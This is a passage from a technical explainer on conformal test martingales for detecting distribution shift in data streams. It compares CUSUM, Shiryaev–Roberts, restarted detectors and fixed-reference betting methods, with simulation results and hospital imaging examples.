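Ville's bound is often loose. In an example with bets of this form, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates that the chance of a false alarm within 200 observations is about 2.5%, half the permitted 5%. Because the p-values have a known distribution when nothing changes, a user can simulate the bets and look for a lower threshold that still keeps the false alarm rate within the permitted limit.

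### What a long quiet period costs

Without a shift, the gambler's average wealth stays at 1, but only because very large gains on a few streams offset losses on most others. The bet with ε = −2 lowers the natural logarithm of wealth by 0.307 per observation on average. After 100 observations the logarithm has typically fallen by about 31, give or take 10. A fall of 31 leaves the gambler with less than a trillionth of the original stake.

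If the shift then comes and every p-value is 0.05, each observation adds only 0.64 to the logarithm. The gambler needs about 53 observations to recover the losses and reach 20, compared with 5 if the shift had come at the start. After 1,000 quiet observations, it would take about 483 to raise the alarm.

Smaller bets lose more slowly. With ε = −1, the average loss is 0.045 per observation, and the alarm takes 9 observations at the start and only 21 after 100 quiet ones. But smaller bets only delay the problem. In simulations for *Retrain or not retrain*, a cautious mixture of bets had a median wealth of about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million observations without a shift.

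### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. Its conformal version compares the gambler's wealth with its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold c. The ratio follows the rule

Cₙ = f(pₙ) × max(Cₙ₋₁, 1).

In effect, whenever the gambler has less than 1, someone tops the money up to 1 before the next bet. In the example, five p-values of 0.05 are then enough to reach 20, no matter how long the stream was quiet beforehand.

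Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, tested this rule on simulated, normally distributed data whose mean changed. At the same level of false alarms, its delays in detecting the change were not much longer than those of the best classical methods, which require knowing the distributions before and after the change.

The top-ups are free money, however, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. In a long enough stream, a run of small p-values will eventually cause a false alarm. The guarantee that remains is easier to derive from the Shiryaev–Roberts method. There a new gambler enters with 1 before every observation, all of them place the same bet, and the alarm comes when their total wealth reaches c:

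Rₙ = f(pₙ) × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1).

After n observations the gamblers have brought in a total of n. Since every bet is fair, their average total wealth at the time of the alarm equals the average number of observations until then. The total is at least c when the alarm sounds, so the average time to a false alarm is at least c. Vovk derives the guarantee for CUSUM from this one, using the fact that CUSUM counts only the richest gambler's wealth and so never raises an alarm earlier.

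*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses the same argument to bound early false alarms. By observation m, the gamblers have brought in a total of m, so the probability of an alarm by then is at most m/c.

With c = 20, these guarantees are nearly worthless, because they allow a false alarm every 20 observations on average. A hospital that wants an average of at least 10,000 observations between false alarms needs c = 10,000. An alarm then takes 15 observations with p-values of 0.05, rather than the 5 needed with c = 20, but the delay no longer grows with the length of the quiet period.

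### Two ways to limit false alarms

The original martingale limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts instead set a lower limit on the average time to a false alarm (the average run length). *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) describes this as the difference between a fixed budget and one that grows with time.

If a detector's average time to a false alarm (its average run length) is finite, it has a 100% chance of eventually raising a false alarm on an endless stream. Any chance of never raising one would make that average infinite.

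A limit on the probability of any false alarm suits decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as withdrawing a diagnostic system from use. A minimum average run length suits routine monitoring, where an alarm only means that a technician checks a scanner before monitoring resumes. A hospital that reads 10,000 images a month could set c = 120,000, for an average of at least a year between false alarms. If the procedure is restarted after each alarm, false alarms make up at most 1/c of observations in the long run (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2024, *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*).

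A detector can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. If it raises one immediately in half of all streams and after 240,000 images in the other half, its average run length is about 120,000 images. The bound m/c on the chance of a false alarm in the first m images rules this out. With c = 120,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first month is at most 8.3%.

Even so, the time to a false alarm varies widely. *Retrain or not retrain* simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts method with a threshold of one million. The average time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, a little above the threshold because the total wealth usually jumps past it. But the median was 781,000, and a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000. For users who need to plan retraining in advance, the paper instead calibrates CUSUM by simulation. With a threshold of 400,000, only 820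 of 100,000 simulated streams had a false alarm within a million observations. The general bound on the probability of a false alarm within m observations is m/c, where c is the threshold. Here it equals 2.5, so it doesn't limit the probability at all.

The same paper compared the three methods on wine data. A model learned to predict quality ratings from the chemistry of white wines, and the stream consisted of 1,000 other white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The thresholds were 100 for the original martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and one million for Shiryaev–Roberts. With a neural network's prediction errors as scores, the median detection delays were 55, 55 and 51 wines, respectively. With the distance to the nearest training wine as the score, they were 29, 29 and 27. The original martingale was no slower than CUSUM after 1,000 observations without a shift, because its cautious bets had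 lost little and its threshold was much lower. The paper calculates that the two are equally fast after about 900 such observations if the CUSUM threshold rises with time.

### Mixtures of bets

A betting function makes money only if it fits the way the p-values change. A gambler who doesn't know what to expect can divide the initial stake among several betting functions and add up the results, which is still a fair game. If the stake is split equally among three, the total is never less than a third of what the best one would have produced with the whole stake, so the natural logarithm of the wealth lags by at most 1.1.

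The Simple Jumper, the mixture used in the wine experiment, has three accounts, with ε = −1, 0 and 1. The first bets on small p-values, the second doesn't bet, and the third bets on large p-values. Before each observation, the method takes 1% of every account and divides the total equally among the three, so it can switch its bets if the p-values change direction.

These linear bets can profit only from a change in the average p-value. If scores become more spread out around the same center, p-values pile up near 0 and 1, and their average may stay at 0.5. Hallberg Szabadváry adds bets with curved functions, such as 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1). With ε = 1, this multiplies wealth by about 1.7 when p is 0.05 or 0.95 and halves it when p is 0.5. Other polynomials target lopsided changes. Tracking every combination of these bets soon takes too much computation, so the paper gives an approximation whose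 computation grows only in proportion to the number of polynomials.

Mixtures and CUSUM can work badly together because CUSUM restarts the total wealth but not its division among the bets. Suppose a gambler puts half the stake on ε = −2 and half on ε = 1, with no transfers between the accounts. After 100 observations without a shift, the first account has typically lost far more than the second and holds only about four trillionths of the total. If every p-value is then 0.05, the total wealth keeps falling for about 21 observations, until the first account catches up. A CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 20 takes about 27 observations, whereas a gambler who divided a fresh stake equally would reach 20 in 6. The 1% transfers in the Simple Jumper limit this problem by ensuring that every account begins each bet with at least a third of a percent of the total.

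### Restarts with shrinking stakes

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, restart the whole mixture before every observation. They also found a way to combine restarts with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The gambler who enters before observation k gets a stake wₖ, and all the stakes together add up to at most 1. Money for future gamblers waits in reserve. The total is then a fair game that starts from at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies again. For a single betting function, the active gamblers' wealth follows

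Sₙ = f(pₙ) × (Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ).

If every stake is 1 instead, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. The choice of stakes therefore determines which kind of false-alarm limit the detector has.

Stakes of 1/(k(k + 1)) add up to 1. After 100 quiet observations, the next gambler starts with 1/10,302 and must multiply it by about 206,000 to reach 20. With ε = −2 and p-values of 0.05, that takes 20 observations, compared with 53 for the original martingale. After 1,000 quiet observations, it takes 27 instead of 483. The delay stays short because the new gambler has no losses to recover and the logarithm of the starting stake falls slowly as k grows.

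Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of the older detectors can grow much faster. In one example, the gambler uses the betting function that exactly matches the new distribution, and the shift comes after T observations with no earlier alarm. Even so, once T is large, the delay is almost certain to exceed any fixed fraction of T below 9%. For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with an average run length of γ, they give examples where the delay is at least of order √γ, although order log γ is possible.

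The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts examples support a narrower conclusion. In the first example, the bet favors large p-values but the shift moves them toward the middle, so the gambler keeps losing after the shift. The second example has the mixture problem described above. With a single betting function and equal stakes, the new detectors are identical to the old ones.

### KL divergence and the shortest possible delay

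The shortest possible delay depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, the same measure that kdq-trees apply to counts. If the data have density p₀ before the shift and p₁ after it, then

KL = average of log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) over observations x from the new distribution.

When the data shift from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to N(μ,1), the logarithm inside the average is μx − μ²/2. The new observations average μ, so the KL divergence is μ²/2, which is 0.72 for μ = 1.2.

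The KL divergence is also the fastest rate at which a gambler can get rich. For this shift, Vovk and colleagues derive the best betting function when there are many old observations to compare with:

f(p) = exp(μz − μ²/2),

where z is the value that an N(0,1) variable exceeds with probability p. With μ = 1.2, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies wealth by 3.5 and a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. After the shift, the logarithm of wealth grows by 0.72 per observation on average. Before the shift it falls by 0.72 per observation, so without restarts, a gambler with this ideal bet needs about as many observations to recover as there were before the shift.

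With suitable stakes, the restarted detector of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas has a delay of about log T / KL. For a shift to N(1.2,1), that is 9.6 observations if T is 1,000 and 19.2 if T is a million. The version with a guaranteed average run length γ has a delay of about log γ / KL, or 12.8 observations for γ = 10,000. They also prove matching lower bounds for shifts that come late in the stream, so the ratio of these delays to those of the best detector designed for the two distributions approaches 1 as T or γ grows.

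For realistic streams, the terms that first-order theory ignores can be as large as the main term. The stakes that give the best rate are wₖ = 1/log(e + k − 1) − 1/log(e + k). After 1,000 quiet observations, a gambler starting with such a stake has to increase the logarithm of their wealth by about 13.8 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. At a gain of 0.72 per observation, that takes about 19 observations, about twice the 9.6 that the first-order formula gives.

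The detector must also find a good bet without knowing the new distribution. It divides the stream into short blocks and makes a histogram of the p-values in the latest complete block. It then reorders the possible ranks in the next block so that those common in the histogram count as high, and mixes many bets on high values. The reordering uses only earlier p-values, so the reordered p-values are still independent and uniform when nothing has changed. The result holds for any pair of distributions with a finite, positive KL divergence if every new observation was possible before the shift. But a score that discards information lowers the divergence and lengthens the delay.

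This generality takes a lot of computation. The published algorithm updates t(t + 1)/2 bets at observation t, or about 500,000 at the thousandth observation and 50 million at the ten-thousandth. The formula for a single betting function takes one addition and one multiplication.

### What the simulations found

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated the simpler version, with raw observations as scores and one fixed betting function, 0.15 × p^(−0.85). The data changed from N(0,1) to N(1.2,1), and the probability of a false alarm was capped at 5%. For each change time, they ran 50 streams and watched them for five times as long after the change as before it.

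| Observations before the shift | Alarms, original martingale | Alarms, restarted | Median delay, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | no alarm within 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The restarted detector's delay hardly changes from 500 observations onward, as the theory predicts. The delay is longer than the theoretical minimum partly because the betting function fits the shift poorly. After the shift, log wealth grows by only about 0.28 per observation, compared with 0.72 for the best bet.

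The comparison puts the original martingale at a disadvantage, because this bet loses about 1.05 per observation when nothing has changed. After 1,000 observations with no change, it would take about 3,700 strange ones to recover. The Simple Jumper loses only about 0.004 per observation, which is why the original martingale did much better on the wine data. Restarts matter most when the bets are aggressive or the period before a change is very long.

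False alarms were much rarer than the limit allowed. In 1,000 streams without a shift, each with 2,000 observations, the original martingale raised an alarm in 0.3% and the restarted one in 0.1%. The stakes reserved for later gamblers partly explain these low rates.

The restarted detector missed most shifts that came after only 250 observations. Each new observation joins the reference data, so the new distribution gradually stops looking unusual and the p-values drift back toward uniform. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because the gambler can profit only while the p-values are not uniform. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no detector can fully avoid this problem if it limits the probability of a false alarm for every possible distribution. When the shift comes after a fixed number of observations and the new distribution produces only values that were possible before, such a detector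 always has some chance of never raising an alarm. Apart from the observations before the shift, the stream looks exactly like one that had the new distribution all along.

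## Should new observations be added to the reference data?

A hospital that monitors a stream of images can add each score to the reference data after testing it, or keep the reference data fixed. If the reference set grows, shifted scores enter it after a shift, and later shifted scores start to look normal. If the set stays fixed, the p-values are no longer independent, and an ordinary conformal test martingale raises too many false alarms. Three papers from 2026 present betting methods that avoid these excess false alarms with a fixed set. Their methods usually detect shifts sooner than a growing set does, but a growing set can be faster when the hospital starts with few reference images and collects many ordinary ones before the shift.

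### How a growing set absorbs a shift

Shaer and colleagues call this problem test-time contamination. They simulated 100 reference scores and 300 ordinary scores from N(0,1), followed by 2,000 scores from N(1,1). The p-values jumped away from 0.5 right after the shift, then drifted back as shifted scores accumulated in the reference data. For these distributions, the average p-value of a shifted score works out to 0.24 against the old scores alone, 0.37 once the reference data contain 400 old and 400 shifted scores, and 0.46 after all 2,000 shifted scores have been added. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which uses growing-set p-values to monitor a model's calibration, also notes that the signal fades this way.

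Contamination matters much less when many observations precede the shift. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas compare the p-value with the one we would get if we knew the old distribution exactly. If T observations came before the shift and ℓ after it, the two p-values differ by at most ℓ/(T + ℓ), plus the error from estimating the old distribution from T observations. After 8,000 ordinary images, contamination from 50 shifted ones can therefore change a p-value by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

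After an early shift, contamination also limits the total evidence. For a small shift, the best bet raises the logarithm of wealth at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the average p-value's distance from 0.5. That distance shrinks in proportion to T/(T + ℓ). The squares of this factor sum to about T, so an endless stream of shifted observations provides only about as much evidence as T undiluted ones would.

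### Why a fixed set needs different bets

If the reference set is fixed, the p-values of ordinary images average 0.5 over all possible reference sets, but not for the particular set in use. For a set of 100 images, the average is typically off by about 0.03. A gambler who learns the direction of this error can make money even when the distribution hasn't shifted. With the best linear bet of the kind described earlier, wealth grows by about 0.5% per image and reaches 20 after about 600 ordinary images. With 1,000 reference images, reaching 20 takes about 6,000 ordinary images. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, a martingale that didn't account for this error exceeded its 5% false-alarm limit even with large reference sets.

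An evaluation can't reveal the errors caused by a finite reference set if its test data are drawn from that same set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of at most 1% for four classifiers, using a monitor with 500 fixed reference scores. But the test streams were drawn at random from those 500 scores, so their distribution matched the reference set exactly.

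### Charging each bet for estimation error

The solution of Shaer and colleagues is to charge the gambler a fee that covers the largest plausible error in the reference distribution. Let u be the share of reference scores at or below the new score, so an unusually high score has u close to 1. The gambler chooses a bet η between −1 and 1, where a positive η is a bet on high scores. The new score then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

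b = 1 + κ × (η(u − 1/2) − |η|ε), with κ = 1/(1/2 + ε).

The fee is |η|ε, and κ scales the bet so that the multiplier stays between 0 and 2. The number ε is the half-width of a confidence band around the reference distribution. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n reference scores, every possible score has a u within ε of the true probability of a score that low or lower. With δ = 0.1, ε is 0.122 for n = 100 and 0.039 for n = 1,000.

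Without a shift, the gambler can't expect to profit. If there are no ties, the true probability of a score at or below an ordinary new score is uniform between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2. If the band holds, the average of u is therefore within ε of 1/2. The expected gain from η(u − 1/2) is at most |η|ε, which the fee cancels.

The fee is high for small reference sets. The implementation keeps η between −0.5 and 0.5. At η = 0.5 with 1,000 reference scores, a new score above all of them multiplies wealth by 1.43, and one in the middle multiplies it by 0.96. With 100 reference scores, these multipliers fall to 1.30 and 0.90. A constant bet can make money in the long run only if the shift moves the average of u by more than ε. For normally distributed scores, the mean must shift by about 0.44 standard deviations with 100 reference scores, or 0.14 with 1,000.

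The fee could probably be lower. The band covers the largest error at any score, but a bet of this form is affected only by the error in the average of u. With 100 reference scores, that error is below 0.048 in about 90% of reference sets, so a fee based on 0.048 instead of 0.122 would give about the same protection.

### The exact odds of the next rank

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the penalty by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on each other. Suppose a hospital has three reference scores, which divide the number line into four cells. Without a shift, the first new score has a 1/4 chance of landing in each cell. If it lands in the top cell, above all three reference scores, that suggests the reference scores happen to be low. The second new score then has a 2/5 chance of landing in the top cell and a 1/5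 chance of landing in each of the others. If the first three new scores all land in the top cell, the fourth has a 4/7 chance of landing there too.

In general, n reference scores form n + 1 cells. If Nⱼ earlier new scores fell in cell j, the probability that new score number t falls there is

(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t).

The formula comes from counting the gaps between scores. Before new score t arrives, there are n + t − 1 scores, which leave n + t gaps, including the two at the ends. Under exchangeability, the next score is equally likely to fall in any gap, regardless of the order of the earlier scores. A cell that already contains Nⱼ new scores consists of Nⱼ + 1 gaps, so the next score falls in it with probability (Nⱼ + 1)/(n + t).

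This process is a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colors. Each drawn ball goes back with another of the same color, just as each new score splits its gap in two and so adds one gap to its cell. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* had already given this urn law for batches of conformal p-values in 2023. Kuang and Xia derive it by treating the true probabilities of the cells as unknown and updating them after each score, then use it to set fair odds for a stream.

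Before each score, the gambler divides their wealth among the cells. If the score lands in a cell with probability π that holds a share q of the wealth, the wealth is multiplied by q/π. In the example with three reference scores, suppose the gambler always puts 55% on the top cell and four scores in a row land there. Without a shift, the successive probabilities of these hits are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7, so the multipliers are 2.2, 1.375, 1.1 and 0.96, and wealth reaches only 3.2. A gambler who assumed a probability of 1/4 every time would reach 23 and raise an alarm at the 5% level. This gambler would calculate the chance of four such hits as 0.4%, but without a shift it is the product of the four probabilities above, which is 1/35, or 2.9%.

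The fourth multiplier is below 1 because the odds adapt to the stream, so a fixed reference set doesn't fully avoid dilution. In the bets that Kuang and Xia use, the average gain from a shift falls in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), much as it does with a growing set. The two approaches are closely related because the rank of a new score among all earlier scores determines which cell it falls in. A bet on cells is therefore also a bet on the growing-set p-value, with a betting function that keeps track of the original reference scores. An ordinary bet on that p-value also depends on how the new score compares with other shifted scores, which adds only noise that the bet on cells leaves out.

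### Bets on order and on spread

The odds are fair for any division of the gambler's wealth, so the choice of bet affects only power. Kuang and Xia use two kinds:

- The order bet gives each new score the value u − 1/2, so it can profit when scores become generally higher or lower.
- The dispersion bet gives it |2u − 1| − 1/2, which is high at both ends of the reference distribution and low in the middle, so it can profit when scores become more or less spread out.

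Each method subtracts this value's mean under the cell probabilities, so the resulting payoff Z has mean zero when nothing has changed. It then multiplies wealth by 1 + λZ. The online Newton step, a learning rule that Shaer and colleagues also use, adjusts λ toward values that would have earned more on earlier scores.

Like the linear bets described earlier, the order bet can't profit when scores only become more spread out. If their distribution changes from N(0, 1) to N(0, 1.5²), the average of u stays at 1/2, but the average of |2u − 1| rises from 0.5 to 0.626, which the dispersion bet can detect.

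Kuang and Xia tested this shift and two others that kept the mean at 0 and the variance at 1 but changed the shape of the distribution. With 1,000 reference scores and 1,000 shifted ones, the dispersion bet nearly always detected all three shifts. The order bet, the method of Shaer and colleagues, and the growing-set martingale, which all use linear bets, almost never detected any of them. A gambler who splits the stake equally between the order bet and the dispersion bet can detect the kinds of shift that each one detects.

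### Restarting bets for late shifts

The learning rule adapts slowly after a long period without a shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that the method of Shaer and colleagues took a median of 24 observations to detect a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1) at the start of the stream, but 216 if the shift came after 4,000 observations. The learning rule takes smaller steps as data accumulate, so it needed many shifted observations to build up a large bet. Lost wealth was not the main cause of the delay, because the method sets small bets to zero and had lost little by the time of the shift.

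Liu and colleagues keep the fee but treat the bet as an investment portfolio. The gambler holds some wealth in cash and invests the rest in two assets, one that pays off when scores rise and one that pays off when they fall. Their returns are the multipliers b for η = 1 and η = −1. For example, a bet of η = 0.3 means holding 30% in the first asset and 70% in cash. The gambler can then use Cover's universal portfolio (1991), which spreads money over all constant portfolios and lets each one grow. Over any period, the logarithm of its wealth is at most ln(2m + 1) below that of the best constant portfolio, where m is the number of observations.

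They start a new universal portfolio before every observation. As in the restarted detector of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the stakes add up to 1. The portfolio that starts at observation s gets

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

After 4,000 quiet observations, the next new portfolio starts with a stake of about 2.5 millionths. The natural logarithm of its wealth must grow by an extra 12.9 to make up for this small stake, but it has no old data to slow its learning.

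Shaer and colleagues prove a bound on the detection delay only for shifts at the start of the stream. With enough reference data, Kuang and Xia's bound grows roughly with the square root of the length of the quiet period before the shift, and Liu and colleagues' bound grows with the logarithm of that length. Liu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for detectors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

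The restarts take a lot of computation. For 12,000 observations, the faster of their two algorithms took 43 seconds but used 7.8 GiB of memory. They estimate that 32 GiB would be enough for about 20,000 observations, or two months of images at a hospital that reads 10,000 a month. Kuang and Xia's method only needs to store a count for each of the n + 1 cells.

### What the false-alarm guarantees cover

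The methods of Shaer and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give reference-conditional validity with high probability. For at least a share 1 − δ of reference sets, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The guarantee doesn't cover the other sets, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most

α × (1 − δ) + δ = α + (1 − α)δ.

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, as in the simulations, the overall limit is 14.5%. A hospital that wants a limit of 5% could choose δ = 0.025 and α = 0.0256. It would then raise an alarm at a wealth of 39 instead of 20, and with 100 reference images ε would rise from 0.122 to 0.148.

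Kuang and Xia guarantee marginal validity at level α. With α = 0.05, that guarantee alone would allow one hospital in ten to have a 50% chance of a false alarm, as long as the other nine had no chance of one. The guarantee of Shaer and colleagues with δ = 0.1 would allow one hospital in ten to have a 100% chance of a false alarm, but the other nine would each have at most a 5% chance.

Actual false alarm rates were much lower than these worst cases. Kuang and Xia simulated 10,000 streams of 20,000 ordinary observations for each of several reference sizes, and no method's false alarm rate exceeded 5%. Liu and colleagues tested their own method and that of Shaer and colleagues with 10 to 5,000 reference scores, and each method raised a false alarm in at most 1% of streams at every size.

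But ties can break the method of Shaer and colleagues. Kuang and Xia tested it on scores that were 0 or 1 with equal probability in both the reference data and the stream. It raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, while their own order bet did so in 3.4%. A score of 1 has u = 1 and a score of 0 has u ≈ 0.5, so u averages about 0.75 instead of 0.5. The method's proof assumes no ties. Breaking ties at random would restore that condition, and a hospital would need to do this if its classifier often gives exactly the same confidence.

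### Results on simulated data and images

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the growing-set martingale and the fee-based method of Shaer and colleagues. They used normally distributed scores and ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption such as noise and blur. For ImageNet-C, the score was the entropy of a pretrained classifier's output. The table shows the median number of observations from the shift to the alarm.

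| Data | Reference scores | Quiet observations | Growing set | Fixed set, fee | Fixed set, fee and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) to N(1,1) | 1,000 | 0 | 31 | 24 | 22 |
| N(0,1) to N(1,1) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 227 | 216 | 54 |
| ImageNet-C | 100 | 1,000 | 80.5 | 130.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 100 | 8,000 | 250.5 | 388 | 114.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 78 | 84.5 | 42 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 8,000 | 264 | 244.5 | 50.5 |

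The growing set did best with 100 reference images and 1,000 quiet ones. By the time of the shift, it contained 1,100 clean scores and had no penalty, while the fixed-set methods still had 100 scores and a wide band. It detected every shift within 2,000 images, while the fixed-set methods detected 92% to 93%. The difference was greatest for the subtlest group of corruptions. After 8,000 quiet images, the growing set took a median of 383.5 images to detect these, compared with 1,064.5 for the restarted method. Shaer and colleagues likewise recommend their method only for reference sets of about 500 or more.

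The growing set was slower on the simulated data, probably more because of the size of its bets than because of contamination. When it raised the alarm for the immediate shift, only about 3% of its reference scores were shifted ones, too few to explain the delay. In the implementation that Kuang and Xia describe, the growing-set martingale can multiply its wealth by at most 1.25 per observation, so it needs at least 14 observations to reach 20. The fee-based method can multiply its wealth by at most 1.43 per observation, so it needs at least 9.

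In nine simulations with 1,000 reference scores and immediate, delayed or gradual shifts, Kuang and Xia measured how many observations each method needed to detect 80% of shifts. Their order bet needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the fee-based method. When the data shifted from N(0,1) to N(2,1) after 4,000 observations without a shift, the order bet needed 113 observations and the fee-based method needed 147. In the same setting, Liu and colleagues found a median delay of 30 observations for their restarted method and 122 for the fee-based one, so restarts seem to help much more than exact odds when the shift comes late. A method could use both restarts and exact odds, because Kuang and Xia's odds are fair for any bet that depends only on earlier ranks, but neither paper tests this combination.

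Exact odds matter most when reference data are scarce. Kuang and Xia tested reference sets of 20 to 50 images on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with similar corruptions. The score was again a classifier's entropy, and the corruption began with the stream's first image. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect 80% of the most severe corruptions.

| Reference images | Order bet | Order and dispersion bets | Growing set | Fixed set, fee |
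|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

This experiment uses δ = 0.05, which gives ε = 0.30 for 20 reference images. A bet on high scores can therefore gain in the long run only if corrupted images score higher, on average, than at least 80% of the clean ones. Contamination is also severe, since 90% of the growing set is corrupted after 176 corrupted images.

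### Two limits on fixed reference data

Kuang and Xia prove that a test that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α for every reference set and every distribution is useless, because it would detect any shift with probability at most α. Suppose a hospital's reference images come from an old scanner and its stream comes from a new one. At a second hospital, almost all images have always come from the new scanner, but the reference images happen to be the same old-scanner images. Nothing has shifted at the second hospital, so the test may raise an alarm there with probability at most α. The test receives the same reference set and almost the same stream at both hospitals, so the probability of an alarm can be only slightly higher at the first. This difference shrinks to zero as old-scanner images become rarer at the second hospital.

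This is consistent with the guarantee of Shaer and colleagues, which is allowed to fail for a share δ of reference sets. If old-scanner images make up 0.1% of the second hospital's images, the chance that 100 randomly chosen reference images all come from the old scanner is 10⁻³⁰⁰. The guarantee can fail for that set and still hold for 90% of sets. A smaller δ makes the guarantee stricter, but the formula for ε shows that ε grows as δ approaches 0. Once ε reaches 1/2, no bet can make money.

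The second limit is a cap on power that applies even to marginal validity. Suppose the reference data come from an old distribution P and the stream from a new distribution Q. Even an endless stream looks the same as one that followed Q all along, so the only evidence of a shift is in the n reference scores. No test can therefore detect the shift more often than the best test of whether those n scores came from P or Q. For a shift in the mean of normally distributed scores by μ standard deviations, the cap at the 5% level is

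Φ(√n × |μ| − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable is below x. For a shift of 0.5 and 10 reference scores, this is about 47%, however long the stream. It rises to 72% with 20 reference scores and 95% with 44.

Shaer and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects a shift with probability 1, but only for reference sets where the shift moves the average of u by more than the correction ε. With 10 reference scores and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.39, while a shift of 0.5 moves the average by only about 0.14, so few reference sets of that size would meet the condition.

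The cap applies to every test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the distribution, including tests with a growing reference set. But ordinary observations that arrive before the shift also provide evidence about P, so they count toward n. If 90 of them follow the 10 reference scores, the cap for a shift of 0.5 rises from 47% to more than 99.9%.

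## Which scoring function detects a shift soonest?

Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the quality of a score determines how many anomalies a conformal test finds. It doesn't affect the test's false-alarm limit. In theory the best score is the density ratio, which measures how much more common an observation is after the shift than before. Nobody knows this ratio in advance, but a classifier can learn to approximate it from new data. When there are few new observations, simpler scores that measure how far an observation lies from the old data often work better.

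### Invisible shifts

Suppose a hospital describes each image by two independent features, brightness and sharpness, each following N(0,1), and uses brightness alone as the score. A new scanner then raises the average sharpness by five standard deviations and leaves brightness unchanged. The old and new images are easy to tell apart by sharpness, but their scores have the same distribution. The p-values therefore stay uniform, and neither more images nor a better betting function will help detect the shift.

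A score that uses both features can also miss a shift. If the score is brightness plus sharpness, it doesn't change when a scanner raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The entropy of a classifier's output is the same whether the probability of cancer is 99% or 1%, so if the classifier is equally certain about sick and healthy women, entropy won't change when cancer becomes more common.

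Most scores capture part of a shift but not all of it. Suppose the score measures position along a line at 60 degrees to the direction of the shift. The score then moves by only half the size of the shift. For normally distributed data, the KL divergence grows with the square of the movement, so the score keeps a quarter of it, and detection takes about four times as long. With 50 independent features and a line in a random direction, the score keeps 2% of the divergence on average.

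### How much information a score loses

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the KL divergence between the new and old scores is never higher than the divergence between the new and old observations. For a shift after T observations, their detector's delay is about log T / KL, where KL is the divergence between the scores, so a scoring function that loses more of the divergence takes longer to detect the shift.

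The loss comes from giving the same score to observations that carry different evidence about the shift. Suppose type A images go from 10% to 20% of the total, and type B images go from 20% to 10%. If both types get the same score, the shift goes undetected because together they make up 30% of images before and after. But if B had gone from 5% to 10%, both types would have doubled in frequency, and giving them the same score would lose nothing.

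A score therefore keeps all the information exactly when it determines the density ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x). The ratio itself meets this condition, and so does any strictly increasing function of it, such as its logarithm.

Some impractical scores also meet the condition. For example, an image's pixel values could be written as the digits of one enormous number, which would discard no information. But ranks that had become more common would be scattered among ranks that had become rarer, and a gambler would need a vast amount of data to learn the pattern. The density ratio gives the highest ranks to the examples that are the strongest evidence of a shift, so a simple bet on high scores can exploit them.

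In the earlier example of a shift from N(0,1) to N(1.2,1), the density ratio is exp(1.2x − 0.72), which increases with x, so the raw value x is an ideal score. The table compares it with two scores that discard part of x, using the formula log T / KL for a shift after 1,000 observations.

| Score | KL divergence | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.72 | 9.6 |
| Sign of x | 0.34 | 20.5 |
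| Distance from 0 | 0.30 | 23 |

The sign is positive for half of the old observations and 88.5% of the new ones. It keeps a little less than half of the raw value's divergence, so the delay roughly doubles. The loss grows with the shift, because the sign's divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. If the mean moves by 3, the raw value has a divergence of 4.5 and the sign only 0.68.

### What common scores see and miss

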